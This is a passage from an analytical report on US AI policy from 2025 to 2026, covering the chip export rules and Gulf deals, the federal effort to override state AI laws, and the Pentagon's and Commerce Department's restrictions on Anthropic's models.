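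Officials also wanted "the world's AI" to run "on American rails", which is the goal in the market-share version of the race reading. They tried to combine this goal with denial by offering access to large numbers of chips in return for good security.

### Objections and the decision not to enforce it

Nvidia objected the same day in a statement by Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs. Finkle called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. He argued that it covered technology already common in gaming computers and would do nothing for American security. Appealing to Trump, who would take office a week later, he contrasted the rule with the approach of the first Trump administration, which he said had understood that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

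Governments outside the group of 18 had a different complaint. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration* (2025) named Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel among the capped countries, and Science Business's *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) counted 17 members of the European Union. Although the EU is a single market, a company in Germany could buy freely while a competitor across the Polish border could not. The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by Lithuania's foreign ministry, warned of "artificial divisions" in the market. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk", and said they looked forward to working with the next administration.

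Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave reasons that closely matched the objections: the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by making them "second-tier". BIS promised to formally repeal the rule and issue a replacement "in the future". Kessler said the new policy would share American technology with trusted countries and keep it from adversaries.

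On the same day BIS published three guidance documents, and in one it warned companies about the consequences of letting Chinese developers train and run models on American chips. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, reasonably read the announcement as a shift from worldwide licensing to a narrower focus on China's access. But guidance does not create a licence requirement, and for the next eighteen months BIS added none for data centres that rented chips to Chinese companies.

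### What the Gulf states gave in return

Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day BIS dropped the rule. The controls of 2023 already required licences for advanced chips going to the Gulf, so he could use access to them as a bargaining chip. Nvidia agreed to sell 18,000 of its GB300 chips to Humain, a new AI company owned by the Saudi state investment fund, as the first part of a much larger order. In Abu Dhabi two days later, Trump and the Emirati president presented plans for an AI campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of it. News reports described a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

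The Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in their own country. They also promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones, to keep chips from ending up in China. This promise mattered because G42 had once relied on Huawei equipment, which it agreed to remove before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

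Comparing the reported total with the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a country exaggerates the change. The total was ten times the cap and would apply every year, but American companies' chips would not have counted against the cap if the companies had qualified as trusted. G42's share would be 200,000 chips over two years, fewer than the 320,000 the rule would have allowed a trusted company, although each of the newer chips in the Gulf deals is more powerful. The larger difference is in how a buyer qualified. Biden's officials published standards that any company outside the countries of concern could try to meet, whereas Trump negotiated terms with each government and asked for investment in the United States as well as security.

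Progress was slow. In November 2025 Commerce authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting conditions. For G42, that was about a third of what the reported agreement would allow it in one year.

The deals fit the market-share version well, since they tied two wealthy governments to American chips and put American companies in charge of much of the computing. They are also consistent with the rule in the AI Action Plan, published two months later, of selling to allies and denying adversaries. Neither idea explains why the deals required data centres on American soil, unless one assumes computing power in the United States is part of the race. Trump's interest in investment and revenue is a simpler explanation, and the charges he put on chip sales to China support it.

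### Eighteen months without a replacement

After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, sales of advanced chips to the Gulf states still required licences, but sales to Singapore and Malaysia did not. Commerce therefore spent months examining sales to Emirati and Saudi companies that two governments had publicly vouched for, while a little-known cloud company in Singapore could buy as many chips as it could afford.

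Megaspeed was such a company. According to Reuters' *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026), it took that name in March 2023, as it expanded into cloud computing for AI. Garekar reports that it bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia. In October 2025 *The New York Times* reported that federal investigators were looking at whether Megaspeed had helped to move advanced chips to China. That would be smuggling, unlike renting the chips out, which was legal. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls.

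The total that reached Chinese users is uncertain. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the delay allowed "billions of dollars' worth" of restricted Nvidia chips to flow to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, two billion dollars would buy about 67,000 chips, which in one country would have exceeded the Diffusion Rule's basic cap of 50,000. But a buyer could have spread its orders over several countries or applied for trusted status. Enforcing the old rule would have slowed these purchases by an unknown amount.

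*Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick since the autumn of 2025 to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. Marco Rubio oversaw an intelligence memo on the problem, which Lutnick received in May 2026. The article's sources said that Lutnick had blocked action for a year because he feared escalating the trade war with China.

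The official register of rules partly supports this account. Curi and Caputo found that Commerce had not added any company to the Entity List for more than a year. Lutnick's department had stopped using one of its main tools against China, whatever he thought of Megaspeed in particular.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS released the replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its first part covers rented computing power. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case.

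"Significant" means more than 12 million units of the processing score that BIS has used since 2022. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them. Dividing 12 million by 16, the length in bits of a common type of calculation, gives 750,000 trillion operations per second. A data centre running nonstop at that speed would take more than four years to reach 10^26 operations, the training size at which Biden's safety order required companies to report. The limit is therefore far below what a developer needs for a frontier model, which leaves a wide margin in case a company rents from several data centres at once.

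Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the law firm expects the control to apply in harder cases. Operators must add up the computing power of data centres they have linked to work as one. A data centre that starts serving a Chinese company after installing its chips needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Placing the chips inside a foreign-made server does not avoid the control.

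Data centres that were already renting this much computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also made "contestable" claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal, so the rule could cause operators trouble over those rentals too.

The second part requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting conditions, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan,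 2026) describes as monthly reports.

The exemption gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google a clear advantage over local cloud companies in those five countries. The three companies are still subject to the control on renting, which covers foreign data centres whoever owns them. But both parts of the rule work through exports, so they may not cover a data centre inside the United States that rents to a Chinese customer.

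BIS also tightened the checks on factories that make and package chips. These factories must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. Designers in the countries that need licences now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chips made abroad through an intermediary, as Huawei apparently did at TSMC.

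Finally, BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including a control on the weights of advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. Nobody had enforced that control, so removing it changed nothing in practice, but a government set on denying China both chips and models would have had a reason to keep it.

| Buyer or operator | Diffusion Rule, if enforced | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
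|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean cloud company | Free for small orders, then a cap or trusted status | No licence | Licence |
| American cloud company in Singapore | Trusted status, with a limit on its share of capacity | No licence | No licence, but regular reports |
| Emirati company | Free for small orders, then a cap or trusted status | Licence | Licence |
| Foreign data centre renting heavily to a Chinese company | No training of advanced models; ordinary uses allowed | No specific licence requirement | Licence, except for recommendation systems |

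The exception in the last row covers software that suggests products or videos. Garekar gives TikTok's local operations as an example, and ByteDance, which developed TikTok, is also one of China's leading AI developers. The same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model, so BIS will depend on data-centre operators to tell it how their customers use them.

Unlike the caps of the Diffusion Rule, the control on renting applies only when a supplier has "knowledge" of the Chinese customer. Operators will have to trace who ultimately owns each client. BIS threatened foreign governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under American export law, to give them a reason to help. Singapore replied that it was studying the measure and exploring "trusted access" for its companies. Its home affairs ministry complained that American investigators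 had done little to help with Singapore's inquiry into server sales.

### Eight days in November

*The New York Times* reported on 8 November that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Beijing denies the spying allegation. Jensen Huang admitted the affair and resigned on 12 November, and the rule appeared four days later.

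On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for not acting against Megaspeed. Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted it on the Entity List for months, he said, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, 2026; Reuters, *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed*, 2026). Of those four, only State and the Pentagon have regular seats beside Commerce and Energy on the committee that decides listings. Bessent also said that any leakage of chips gave China an advantage in the AI race, according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026).

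Curi and Caputo's sources describe an earlier clash in the White House Situation Room. Bessent reportedly asked why Megaspeed was not on the list, and Lutnick answered that he would look into it. Commerce says the exchange never happened. If it happened when the sources say it did, on 5 November, Bessent raised Megaspeed three days before the affair became public.

Commerce had lost control of drafting the rule by the time it came out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Commerce may have been distancing itself from a rule it disliked, or the Treasury and the National Security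 Council may have wanted the credit.

Asked about the dispute that day, Trump did not take a side. He said one of the two wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", adding, "They both are acceptable but they are different views." He also said he had no plans to replace Lutnick and would not mind seeing Huang back at Nvidia.

### A return to denial, or a reaction to scandal

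The timing suggests that the scandal prompted the rule. The replacement was published about 79 weeks after it was promised. If it had been equally likely to appear in any of those weeks, the chance of its appearing in the week or so after the *Times* story would have been roughly one in 79. Trump was leaving for a summit with Xi Jinping that same week, which could also explain the timing, but *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Nothing new had come out about renting itself, a gap officials had known about for at least three years.

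The rule's content suggests an older plan. If the government had only wanted the story to go away, it could have blacklisted Megaspeed with a short notice. The rule amends ten parts of the export regulations and covers every foreign data centre, so it is unlikely that anyone drafted all of it in eight days. Lawyers had been expecting something like it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the firm Wiley Rein, calls it "long-awaited", and Morrison Foerster says that clients had generally anticipated some of the changes, though not others. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the rule would affect China far more than blacklisting one company would.

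Koren also suggested that the two explanations are connected, because Huang had been one of the main advocates of selling chips to China as a strategy, and the revelations discredited that argument along with him. The scandal probably determined when the rule came out and who wrote it, while its direction came from officials who had favoured denial all along. An observer who held the denial version in May 2025 would have predicted the rule correctly, but would have been wrong about policy for the year and a half before it came out.

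"Return to denial" is still too strong, because the administration left direct sales alone. On 20 November Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits and that "the remote access has been curtailed", according to ABC News. By then BIS had approved 75,000 H200s for Alibaba to import, about a hundred times the number that a data centre in Malaysia could rent to it without a licence. The combined version, in which the United States sells China older chips and withholds the newest, can't explain this either, because the control on renting covers the H200 as well as Blackwell. BIS approved those H200s under the same "case by case" standard that the rule uses, so the rule's effect on China depends on decisions that officials have yet to make.

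### Which test each reading passes

For eighteen months, Commerce put sales and calm relations with Beijing ahead of closing the gap. Calm relations with Beijing are not a goal in either version of the race reading. The November rule put closing the gap first for foreign cloud companies but spared American ones. This fits both versions, because China loses access to chips and Amazon and Microsoft gain customers in Singapore.

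The denial version and Lindblom's version both predict that officials will respond when a control is failing. Officials had evidence of failure by the autumn of 2025 at the latest, and an intelligence memo by May 2026, but the policy did not change until a chief executive's private life was in the news. This is the best piece of evidence so far for the directionless version. It is weaker evidence that the people involved lacked direction, since several of them had been trying to change the policy for consistent reasons.

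Biden's officials took a large step in January 2025, when they put most of the world under caps with the Diffusion Rule, and their successors took another in May, when they dropped the entire scheme before testing any of it. The November 2026 rule was a smaller step. It covered five named countries, compared with about 120 capped under the Diffusion Rule. BIS invited comments on it until 19 January 2027, and officials can tighten or loosen it one licence at a time. Lindblom would have recognised the method, but he expected officials to learn from the last policy, and they had no results to learn from because the Diffusion Rule never operated.

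Coordination was worse on chips in other countries than on direct sales to China. When Commerce wanted looser limits in 2023, Biden's White House overruled it within the same round of rule-making. In 2026 four agencies opposed Commerce for months without effect, and they prevailed when the Treasury and the National Security Council took over the drafting. The president said on the day of the rule that he could accept either policy.

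## The attempt to override state AI laws

Trump could accept either policy on foreign chips, but since 2025 he has consistently wanted one light federal standard in place of state AI laws. He can't impose it himself. Congress can override state law by passing a statute, and courts can strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. The administration and its allies have tried to use Congress, the courts and federal money, but by early December 2026 they still had no national standard.

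### The moratorium in the Senate

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. Republicans had put it in their budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Senate rules limit such bills to budget matters, so senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* puts the sum at $500 million in new funding for BEAD, a federal broadband programme. A state could have kept its AI laws by giving up its share.

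Supporters argued that a patchwork of state and local laws made it harder for American firms to compete with China, according to the Daily Herald. Many Republicans outside Washington were not persuaded. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists 17 Republican governors among the opponents, along with 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the override would undermine state laws protecting children and privacy. She agreed to a five-year version with exemptions with Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, but then abandoned the deal.

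On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Cantwell accepted the goal of staying ahead but rejected the claim that it required suspending consumer protection. She said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that states could keep fighting robocalls and deepfakes while Congress wrote a framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership".

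### Executive Order 14365

Three weeks later the AI Action Plan proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. In the autumn, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill, and Trump warned that China would easily catch up without a single federal standard. SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026) reports that this attempt failed too. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

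The White House text describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy", without naming China, and says that American companies need freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win it. Trump complained that fifty sets of state rules are hard to comply with, that some state laws force ideological bias into models, and that some reach beyond the state's borders. The complaint about compliance is plausibly linked to the race, since compliance takes time and money. The complaint about bias has much less to do with China, yet the only state law he named was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which covers decisions such as hiring and lending.

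An executive order instructs federal agencies. It does not override state law by itself, as the law firm Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains, so companies still had to follow state laws unless a court or Congress intervened. Trump gave the agencies six main tasks.

| Task | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Done on 9 January |
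| Commerce: publish a list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March | Not public by 24 April |
| Commerce: make listed states ineligible for leftover BEAD money | 11 March | Postponed; states still lacked clear guidance on the money on 30 September |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when consumer law overrides state AI laws | 11 March | Proposal in July |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides state ones | 90 days after Commerce's list | No deadline until the list appeared |
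| White House advisers: recommend a law to Congress | None | Framework on 20 March |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) argued that the delays raised doubts about how forcefully the administration could follow through. The order's design made the delays worse, because both the broadband penalty and the FCC's deadline depended on Commerce's list.

The broadband money gave the order its strongest leverage. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reports that $21 billion was at issue, about forty times the sum in the Senate's moratorium. But Trump could withhold it only as far as federal law allowed, and Congress had just refused to attach a similar condition to that smaller sum. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency in charge, said it needed more time to read comments. In September it told states that further guidance was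 not coming soon (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). By the end of the month, senators were pressing for answers (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

The FTC's task rested on an unusual legal argument. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. If a state requires a company to adjust a model's truthful results so that they do not disadvantage a protected group, the argument goes, the adjusted results are deceptive. The company can't obey both laws, so federal law prevails. The weak point is the assumption that the original results are truthful, because a score that predicts how well a job applicant will perform is an estimate and may be biased.

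The FTC published its proposed statement on 7 July 2026, almost four months late. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, replied that the commission could not preempt state laws that Congress had left in place. EFF also argued that letting officials judge which outputs are accurate enough would violate the First Amendment. By then the order's main example was out of date because, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) noted, Colorado had already revised its law.

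### The task force and the courts

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force in a one-page memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which gave it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. On 24 April 2026, the department moved to join a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had filed against Colorado two weeks earlier. The department did not tell Axios whether the task force was behind the move, according to *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

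The Justice Department's press release (2026) quoted one official attacking "woke DEI ideology" and another speaking of "America's success in the AI race". The legal claim matched the first official's complaint. The department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting programmes that promote diversity. A judge can't strike down a state law for slowing the country in the AI race, so the lawyers had to find other grounds.

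Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Stateline reports that the legislature then repealed the disputed provision. This is the closest the administration has come to a success, although Colorado's governor had signed the original law with reservations and legislators had postponed it before Trump's order. The replacement still regulates automated systems used in "consequential decisions" and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

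Minnesota kept its ban on AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures of people, which took effect on 1 August 2026 with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free speech grounds, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed it. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* adds that the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, and that the company appealed the same day.

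No court appears to have ruled on Executive Order 14365 itself, and the Minnesota decision offers little guidance on the order's legal theories. It is hard to see how a nudity tool affects the contest with China. The department's choice of cases suggests it opposed state regulation of AI more generally.

### New laws in the states

Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025 and attributes this activity to the lack of a comprehensive federal law. Trump had contributed to that gap by revoking Biden's reporting requirements for the largest models, the closest thing to a national standard. In September 2025, California restored some of that disclosure with a law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law about a week after Trump's order targeting state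 AI laws.

Illinois went further and required third-party audits, so that developers would not be the only ones checking their own compliance. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers announcing mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved (Mills 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Republican states also passed AI laws. Texas, for example, prohibits developing AI that encourages suicide or crime.

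These laws partly support the complaint about a patchwork. A developer may have to write different reports for California, New York and Illinois. But large developers can usually meet several disclosure rules with much the same documents, and the burden is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Small companies would find it harder to follow different state rules for hiring or lending systems, but those companies are not competing with China at the frontier.

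### The National Policy Framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress its National Policy Framework, the recommendations that Trump's order had called for. The recommendations are nonbinding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). According to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026), the framework was not attached to any bill and left the old disputes over child safety and preemption unresolved.

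The framework would bar states from regulating AI development, unduly burdening lawful uses of AI, or penalising developers when someone else uses a model illegally. States could still enforce general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers and children, and set rules for their own use of AI. They would also keep their power over zoning and the siting of data centres, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*.

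Leaving zoning to the states is an odd choice for an administration that puts the AI race first. A county that refuses a data centre can delay new computing power by years, while a disclosure law mostly creates paperwork. But many voters dislike having data centres nearby, and overriding their local governments would be unpopular. The administration asked for preemption where technology companies wanted it and voters were less likely to object.

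Supporters continued to cite China. Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, warned in a letter to Commerce of ceding "global AI dominance to the Chinese Communist Party". The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* placed the framework in a growing "AI Cold War". But a spokesperson for California Governor Gavin Newsom told the Daily Herald that Trump was trying to "gut laws in California that keep our residents safe". As in the Senate, the dispute was more about what to give up to compete with China than about whether to compete.

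### What Congress wanted in return

Senator Blackburn, who had defeated the moratorium, released her own draft of a national AI law two days before the framework. She named it after Trump and followed most of his priorities, but differed on copyright and developers' liability, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a House draft that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. They would also be audited twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety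 group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of other AI bills. Congress had not enacted a preemption law by early December.

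The terms of these proposals became less favorable to developers over time, although different people wrote them and they were not successive offers in one negotiation. The first version would have blocked state laws for ten years and required almost nothing of developers. Later versions had shorter periods or stronger federal duties, and the September draft included a power that could slow American developers far more than most state laws do. An administration that wanted preemption only to speed up AI development would have to reconsider whether it was worth having on these terms.

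### Stalemate and divided powers

Lindblom's method depends on people agreeing on a next step, so a stalemate is not evidence for his account. It is also weak evidence that there was no strategy, because the Constitution lets a Senate majority, a judge or a state legislature frustrate a president with a detailed plan as easily as one without. If the attempt was about equally likely to fail under both readings, its failure gives little reason to favor either.

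During the stalemate, members of Congress changed their terms after each defeat, much as Lindblom would expect, while the White House kept its aim but tried a different way to achieve it. This persistence is evidence against the version of muddling through in which policy has no direction, but the aim was easy to keep because Trump never had to face the consequences of removing state protections. On chips, where he had the power to act, he reversed himself within months.

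After the override attempt, the race reading remains plausible as an account of the administration's policy, but it explains the policy of the United States as a whole poorly, because senators and governors who also wanted to beat China put other goals first. Even for the administration, dislike of regulation and pressure from technology companies explain the Minnesota case better than the race does.

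### How the case fits the tests

When goals conflicted, the White House put light regulation ahead of the states' freedom to legislate, but it made exceptions for children and zoning. Neither version of the race reading predicts the zoning exception. In Congress, no goal consistently took priority, which fits Lindblom's version of muddling through.

The executive order and the attempt to use the defence bill each came after Congress had rejected an earlier attempt, and the framework came because the order required it. None of the main moves was a response to news from China. The administration learned what Congress would not pass, but there is little sign that it studied how state laws had affected developers.

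The moratorium would have been a very large step, affecting every state for a decade before anyone had tried a shorter pause. The order was equally ambitious but changed little directly, because agencies could only sue, propose rules or threaten to withhold money. The three-year House draft was closer to Lindblom's method because Congress could have reviewed the results when the pause expired.

Federal agencies worked toward the same goal at very different speeds. The Justice Department created its task force a day early, while Commerce and the FTC missed their deadlines. Unlike in the dispute over foreign chips, no department openly argued against overriding state laws.

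## Government restrictions on American frontier models in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration restricted Anthropic far more severely than the disclosure laws of California or New York did, even as it attacked state AI laws as a burden on developers. In March the Pentagon barred Anthropic's models from its systems. In June a Commerce Department letter led the company to switch off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide. Commerce withdrew the letter eighteen days later.

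### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The government already had an office for testing frontier models, Biden's AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security.

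The office's mission changed more than its methods. CAISI stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and kept making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating their models. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. He also wanted it to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, resist burdensome foreign regulation, and secure American dominance of international AI standards.

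MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, CAISI. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw a turn towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie was right about testing. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let officials examine new models before release. But CAISI could only test and advise, and nobody had settled what the government would do if someone found a serious problem.

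### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic says that in June 2024 it became the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. Its terms prohibited the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

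Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a court opinion to describe what happened next. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new wording, and the company refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Trump had meanwhile told all federal agencies to cut ties with the company.

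The Pentagon argued that it could not let a private company dictate how the military uses its tools in an emergency, according to S&P Global. A government preparing for a conflict with China might well accept a slightly weaker model to avoid conditions on its use. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that Anthropic had never sought a role in operational decisions, and that the law required Hegseth to use the least restrictive means of protecting the supply chain.

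The Pentagon could also have simply ended its work with Anthropic and used another supplier, since it had announced a deal with OpenAI within hours of Hegseth's first public threat. The designation went further by stopping defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Trump's ban on the use of Claude by civilian agencies is even harder to justify, because few of them have any use for autonomous weapons.

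The courts split, partly because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that one designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company, which it would probably not have done if it feared sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

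The appeals ruling makes it harder to dismiss the Pentagon's reasons as a pretext, but it doesn't show that the exclusion helped the United States against China. The military gave up a leading American model over two uses that Anthropic would not allow. That decision fits the race reading only if officials thought control over their suppliers mattered more than access to the best models.

### The spring dispute and the order of 2 June

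In the spring of 2026, new models, including Claude Mythos and ChatGPT-5.5-Cyber, proved able to find and exploit software flaws quickly and cheaply. Officials who had sent Congress the light-touch National Policy Framework in March began to disagree about what to do. Some wanted the White House to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", with government approval required before sale. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute objected in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), asking whether officials had ever had a policy if they reacted this way to each advance.

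Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser, David Sacks, had concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, calls the version he signed on 2 June "scaled-back". In early drafts, the government asked developers for 90 days of access before release, and in the final order it asked for 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). But Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the May draft as nearly identical to the June order. If so, officials had made most of their compromises before 21 May.

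In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump tied security to "our global AI dominance" and gave agencies 60 days to set up a two-part system. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, would use classified tests to decide which models had enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They would choose those partners together with the government, so that hospitals, banks and utilities could fix their software before attackers had the same tools.

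Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. This wording did not affect any powers that agencies held under other laws, including export law.

### A letter to one company

Ten days later Lutnick used export law to impose a licence requirement on two models that Anthropic had just released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both had the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse for hacking, and gave selected users Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed.

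Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter rather than writing a regulation. Commerce can use such a letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it let any foreign person use either model, wherever that person was. The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

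Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It could not check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their software lost the service even if all their staff were American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

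Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

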